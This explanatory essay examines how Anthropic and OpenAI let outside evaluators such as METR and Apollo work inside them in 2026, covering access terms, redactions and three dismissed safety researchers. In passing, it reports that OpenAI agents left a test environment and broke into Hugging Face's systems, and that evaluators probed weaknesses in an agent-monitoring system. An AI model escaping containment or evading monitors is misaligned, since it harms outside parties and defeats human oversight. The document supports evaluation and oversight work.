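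These examples also come from organisations that agreed to work together and then to publish. Suppose half of 20 collaborations go well, and the parties publish eight of the ten good ones but only two of the ten bad ones. A reader would see ten cases and conclude that 80% go well. The real publication rates are unknown, but a developer with a veto over publication can keep a disagreement private, and an evaluator that hopes to work with the developer again has a reason not to object.

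OpenAI and Anthropic also account for nearly all the published cases. There is little published evidence on how Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI respond to criticism, and a developer that never lets evaluators in produces no disputes to study. The successes therefore come from willing organisations and don't show what usually happens. The failures may generalise better. OpenAI invited METR's criticism and acted on much of it but still would not disclose its thresholds, and a company that resents outside review is unlikely to be more forthcoming.

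## Does placing evaluators inside AI companies build trust?

In autumn 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let external evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic has largely done this with one evaluator, METR. OpenAI has signed agreements with four, but on much narrower terms than its chief executive had offered. An evaluator inside a company has more chances to learn whether the staff are honest and careful. Whether outsiders should trust the company more depends on what the evaluator may publish and whether employees can talk to it without risking their jobs.

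### Two visits to OpenAI before the promises

METR had already worked inside OpenAI twice that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out long tasks on their own. The researchers could study internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but only with an escort and on OpenAI devices that never left the premises, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The evaluators gave OpenAI a 61-page report on the vulnerabilities they found. The public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators had no right to disclose the redactions independently. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the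 patches.

OpenAI had to trust two outsiders, METR and Redwood, with information that an attacker would want. Readers of the summary had to trust all three organisations, because they couldn't tell what it left out. METR and Redwood said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

The other visit followed a real incident in July, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity exercise left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood examine its internal records of the attack. The researchers had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data.

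If OpenAI had held METR and Redwood to two days, they would have had to write their report from an incomplete record. There is no public evidence that OpenAI left the transcripts out on purpose, and it let the researchers come back. Both evaluators praised the access they eventually got, but they got it because they noticed something was missing and could return to ask for it. This is a good argument for letting evaluators stay longer.

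The published report also reflects OpenAI's influence. OpenAI removed non-public information, and METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to its feedback. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing. They also said that in some decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, they considered the risk that a report might deter developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents.

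The same pressure could affect an evaluator that works inside a company permanently, because it has more access to lose than a visiting evaluator. But if its agreement guarantees access for a long period, it doesn't need a new invitation after each report, so it can be blunter.

### From promises to agreements

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve AI models more slowly, and made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that OpenAI would follow. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), he promised evaluators "employee-like access". Amodei wanted evaluators to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence".

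Later that month Anthropic said that its first embedded evaluator would be Faculty, an AI firm owned by the consultancy Accenture. The two companies had not yet settled what Faculty could see or how it would report its findings. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this first phase, according to Clubic, although Anthropic thinks a government or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for such work.

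In September, evaluators published their own minimum conditions in an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They asked for independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. At the end of the month, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. It lists independent evaluation among its four safety measures but doesn't explain how companies should carry it out.

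The companies were less generous in private negotiations than in their public statements. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators published. The parties had also discussed having company employees watch embedded teams work, and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. By 8 October, Anthropic had reportedly become more flexible.

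Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to approve reports by newer evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports and only redacted confidential information. These replies do not rule out the original claim, because a company can control much of a report without approving every sentence. Reuters had also seen a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

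On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce studies how AI models behave and how well people test them, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of how models work internally.

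### What the two companies agreed to

Anthropic's agreement with METR and OpenAI's with Apollo are the easiest to compare because each brings six people into the company. The table combines reports from CNA, Clubic, Infobae (*Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado*, 2026), UA.News (*OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*) and the blog thezvi.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
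|---|---|---|
| **Staff** | Six | Six |
| **Duration** | No end date reported | Four months |
| **Scope** | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims about whether models covertly work against their developer |
| **Systems** | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams use | Selected models, training data, code and monitoring systems, for agreed models and periods |
| **Limits on access** | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | OpenAI may withhold material for security, intellectual property or technical reasons |
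| **People** | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague | Approved staff whom OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest names |
| **Funding** | METR takes no fee but gets free access to models | OpenAI provides tools and computing, and no fee is reported |
| **Redaction** | Narrow categories defined in advance | Confidential information, including evidence behind conclusions |
| **Veto** | None | None reported over Apollo's conclusions, but a special rule for what employees say |
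| **Right to criticise redactions** | METR can say whether they were justified | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

OpenAI also agreed not to withhold or redact information just because it is unfavourable. That promise is valuable, but if OpenAI broke it by never showing Apollo some material, Apollo couldn't easily tell.

The other three evaluators have narrower tasks at OpenAI:

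- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning to date (training in which a model receives rewards for good results). Within that run METR sets its own priorities. The two sides have agreed only provisionally on a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce will spend six weeks judging the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A follow-up of about eight weeks, in early 2027, should examine how test results affect decisions to release models.
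- Goodfire will use its interpretability tools to monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish some of what it learns.

Anthropic has sorted its evaluators into three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly challenge. The highest tier, which includes only METR, adds access like an employee's. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, and Anthropic will consider promoting it once it has reviewed the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report.

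These tiers let an evaluator earn trust gradually by showing that it can keep secrets and do competent work. But Anthropic decides who moves up, so an evaluator in the lowest tier might soften a critical report to improve its chances. Anthropic could reduce this temptation by publishing the conditions for promotion in advance.

The most unusual rule in Apollo's agreement is that Apollo needs OpenAI's attestation, or independent proof, to publish what an employee says. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the system's logs. Without access to those logs, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

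The rule keeps Apollo from publishing an employee's honest mistake as fact, and an attestation puts OpenAI's reputation behind a claim. But when Apollo asks for an attestation, OpenAI learns what an employee said. If only four approved employees work on the monitoring system, their managers could probably guess who said it. An employee who isn't on the approved list takes a bigger risk by contacting Apollo, because Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them.

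### Why missing information damages trust

In separate papers in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that when a seller withholds information about a product's quality, buyers should assume the quality is as bad as it could be. Their argument applies when buyers know that the seller knows the quality and can prove it, but cannot lie convincingly.

The same reasoning applies to a developer with an internal safety finding. Suppose the finding could be anywhere from 1 (reassuring) to 5 (alarming), and readers think all five are equally likely. If they took silence to mean an average finding, 3, a developer with a 1 or a 2 would be better off publishing. Silence would then mean 3, 4 or 5, which average 4, so a developer with a 3 would publish too. That leaves 4 and 5, which average 4.5, so a developer with a 4 would also publish. Only a developer with a 5 has nothing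 to gain from publishing, so readers can infer that a silent developer has a 5.

Silence is less damning if it could have an innocent cause. Ronald Dye showed this in 1985 for company managers, who may say nothing because they have no news. AI developers may say nothing because they need to protect trade secrets. Suppose half of all findings, good and bad alike, contain a trade secret that the developer can't publish. A developer with an alarming finding that contains no secret can then also stay silent, hoping readers will assume the finding contains one.

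In this example, a developer without a secret publishes a 1, 2 or 3 and hides a 4 or 5. When a developer publishes nothing, readers face seven equally likely cases: any of the five findings with a secret, or a 4 or 5 without one. The average finding across these cases is about 3.4. If real secrets are rarer, readers infer a worse finding from silence, and fewer bad findings stay hidden.

| Findings that contain a real secret | What readers should infer from silence | What a developer hides without a real secret |
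|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| One in ten | 4.3 | 5 |
| Half | 3.4 | 4 and 5 |

AI developers have secrets, and an evaluator may work for several developers at once. Evaluators can also be attacked. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to publicly available models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. To limit the danger from leaks, METR (2026) lets researchers view transcripts only from models they have permission to study. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the work of METR's team inside Anthropic.

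Because trade secrets often bear on risk, outsiders can't tell whether a redaction is necessary or merely convenient, but an evaluator who has read the missing passage often can. In the example, if the evaluator confirms that a finding contains a real secret, readers should infer 3 instead of 3.4. If the evaluator reports that the redaction had no good reason, the developer can no longer cite trade secrets, and readers should assume the worst. An honest developer therefore benefits from giving evaluators the right to criticise its redactions, as Anthropic has done with METR.

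However, a finding can be both a real secret and alarming, and calling its redaction justified would then make the developer look better than it should. The evaluator also needs to say how the missing evidence affects its conclusions, as METR does in some of its work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. Apollo has a similar right to explain the effect of OpenAI's redactions.

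Evaluators can describe only what they have seen. When OpenAI withholds training data from Apollo to protect intellectual property, Apollo can list the questions it couldn't answer but can't say whether the data would have been reassuring. Limits on an evaluator's access therefore damage trust more than redactions in its public report do, because nobody outside the company can judge whether the limits were justified.

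The argument also assumes that readers notice when a report leaves something out, and that they find the omission suspicious. In OpenAI's summer exercise, readers couldn't tell how much OpenAI had redacted. Even when people do notice an omission, they often aren't suspicious enough. Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo found in 2012 that films withheld from critics before release earned 10% to 30% more at the US box office than similar films that critics had reviewed. Cinemagoers evidently didn't realise that studios mostly hide bad films. So an evaluator should point out what is missing from a report rather than rely on readers to spot it.

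### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's response to the attack. The dismissals came while evaluators were still negotiating with OpenAI about access, and raised doubts about whether its staff could safely talk to outsiders.

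OpenAI said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI told the public radio network NPR that they had done so more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It denied firing anyone for raising concerns.

The three give different accounts of what OpenAI told them:

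- Korbak said OpenAI told him, without details and only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that "talking to METR was my job", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.
- Balesni said OpenAI no longer trusted him because he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as a suggestion that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.
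- Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She had once needed the inbox for her work, she said, and had been unable to get the IT department to remove her access afterwards.

On 8 October they published a letter urging OpenAI to keep its promises about embedded evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor models and let its safety researchers talk openly with outsiders. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with these recommendations. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

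OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information the three mishandled, who received it or which rules they broke. Nobody has shown that METR received anything it should not have had, or that OpenAI tolerated the same behaviour from less outspoken employees. The two sides' accounts could both be partly true, because a company can have a valid reason to dismiss someone and still be glad to see a critic leave.

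OpenAI's silence about the details doesn't settle the matter, since employers rarely publish accusations against former staff, partly because of privacy and the risk of a lawsuit. Even so, thezvi argues in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI's record gives people reason to be sceptical. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, for example, has said that OpenAI dismissed him on a pretext after he took security concerns to its board.

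The effect on other employees is the same whoever is right. An engineer who hears that OpenAI dismissed METR's main contact over how he talked to METR, but doesn't know what he did wrong, has good reason to say less to the next evaluator. Evaluators might then get accurate but incomplete answers from people who would otherwise have warned them about a problem. They would also have to wonder whether staff who reassure them feel free to raise concerns.

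The three asked OpenAI for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which could reduce this fear without revealing anything about their own cases. The approved lists in OpenAI's November agreements partly meet this request, since an employee on a list at least knows that they may talk to the evaluator. But being on a list doesn't make clear what an employee may say, and anyone not on one is probably more reluctant to come forward than before.

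### Does OpenAI's pilot keep Altman's promise?

OpenAI's agreements don't provide employee-like access in any ordinary sense. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI's own descriptions of the assessments partly support this. In them, it promises researchers "who can provide context" to Apollo and Transluce but not to METR. Korbak called Altman's statement "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to retract quietly.

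The limits on scope may matter more than the missing Slack account. None of the four evaluators is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies. METR had wanted to survey misalignment broadly, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed assessment is narrower. METR can investigate anything within one training run, but it may need permission to follow up on signs that a problem began in an earlier run.

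OpenAI defends its approach by pointing out that embedded evaluation has no standards. It says it wants to deepen these relationships over time and share what it learns, and that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved lists. A limited pilot has practical advantages. Six people with a defined question and four months may produce a clearer report than six people with access to everything and no plan. A small pilot also limits the damage from problems such as leaks. Four specialists can examine areas that one generalist might miss.

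OpenAI also has legal reasons to be careful. California sued the company in the week it announced the agreements, over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Anything an evaluator writes down could become evidence in court, so OpenAI has a legitimate reason to control informal statements by its staff and a strong motive to keep damaging ones out of an evaluator's report.

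These reasons are convincing for Transluce or Goodfire, since OpenAI may need time to find out what works with them. They are much weaker for METR, which had tested OpenAI's models since GPT-4 and had spent the summer examining OpenAI's monitoring system and its worst incident. OpenAI already knew how METR handled confidential material. If experience with an evaluator justifies wider access, METR should have received the widest, yet its task was in some respects narrower than Apollo's.

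OpenAI also presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, without mentioning Altman's pledge. The accord is vague enough that almost any outside assessment would satisfy it. The same terms would have damaged trust in OpenAI less if the company had said that it still intended to provide employee-like access and would start with a pilot. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it invites outside testers partly to "foster trust" in its evaluations and safeguards. Giving evaluators less than it had promised works against that aim, even if the pilot is sensible.

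Critics can still be too harsh on the programme. No law required it, the evaluators are credible, and they will examine models during training, when problems are easier to fix. Apollo called its agreement an ambitious first step towards broader rights. Apollo has an interest in the arrangement, but it knows the detailed terms better than outside critics do.

### Anthropic's exclusions and choice of evaluators

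Anthropic's terms are better for METR on nearly every point in the table, but their exclusions for customer data and legally privileged material could matter too. Customer data deserves protection, yet some misbehaviour by models may be visible only in customers' conversations. Legal privilege, which keeps communications with lawyers confidential, could cover part of an investigation if Anthropic asked its lawyers to lead it. METR might then be unable to read the most candid account of an incident, even though its agreement lets it publish an assessment.

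Model architecture is the most contentious exclusion. Anthropic worries about leaks, because the same evaluators may work for other companies. But architecture can affect safety. If a design let a model do more of its reasoning in a form people can't read, the model would be harder to monitor for bad intentions, and an evaluator who didn't know the architecture might not discover why. Anthropic says it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. That is reasonable, although it means Anthropic decides when the stakes are high enough.

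A company that may redact only narrow categories of information can also remove a lot, as Anthropic did from METR's November study of AI's effect on research. But METR could tell readers about the cuts, which made the study more trustworthy than if the same passages had been removed without disclosure.

Anthropic also chooses its evaluators. It says they should have expertise, independence, access and freedom to publish, and that independence includes not depending on the company financially. Yet it pays Accenture, and each company plans to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. In other industries, letting companies choose and pay their own inspectors did more than anything else to make those inspectors lenient. Anthropic admits that this funding arrangement should not last, but until somebody else pays, a favourable report from Accenture is weaker evidence than one from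 METR.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and other critics doubt that METR is independent of Anthropic, because both have close ties to the AI safety movement. METR gets free access to models from OpenAI and xAI as well as Anthropic, so that access alone would not give it a reason to favour Anthropic. Bias from a shared outlook is harder to rule out. That outlook could make METR too willing to believe Anthropic's staff, but it could also make METR more worried about AI than the public is, and the November study alarmed people more than it reassured them.

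The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. But it will help OpenAI's researchers debug the models it is assessing, which makes it partly a contractor. An organisation that helps fix a model has some incentive to conclude that the fix worked, so another evaluator should check the result.

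### The first results

METR's November study of Anthropic is the closest thing to a published result from embedding. It showed that an evaluator with deep access could publish a conclusion uncomfortable for the developer. But the work began earlier in the year, before the embedding, so it doesn't show what six people with desks and laptops can learn that visitors can't. When the embedding began, METR promised that its report would "openly describe the scope, access, and other limitations of our work", as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. As of 23 November, METR's list of publications included no report specifically about the embedding.

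OpenAI's new evaluators need more time. Even if Apollo had started on the day of the announcement, its four months would run until mid-March 2027. Apollo plans to publish two reports. One will cover whether training encourages models to work against their developer, and the other will cover how models behave in tests and internal use and whether anyone would notice that behavior. Each report will list the questions Apollo couldn't assess, which should show how much the agreed limits mattered in practice.

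The end of Transluce's first six weeks will be an early test of OpenAI's intentions. Both sides have said they intend to continue in 2027, with access to more models and to information about how OpenAI decides on releases. If Transluce finds serious gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests and OpenAI still goes ahead with the broader assessment, that would be much better evidence of trust than the announcement in November. If the findings are mild, renewing the agreement would be weaker evidence, because it would be easy for OpenAI to do.
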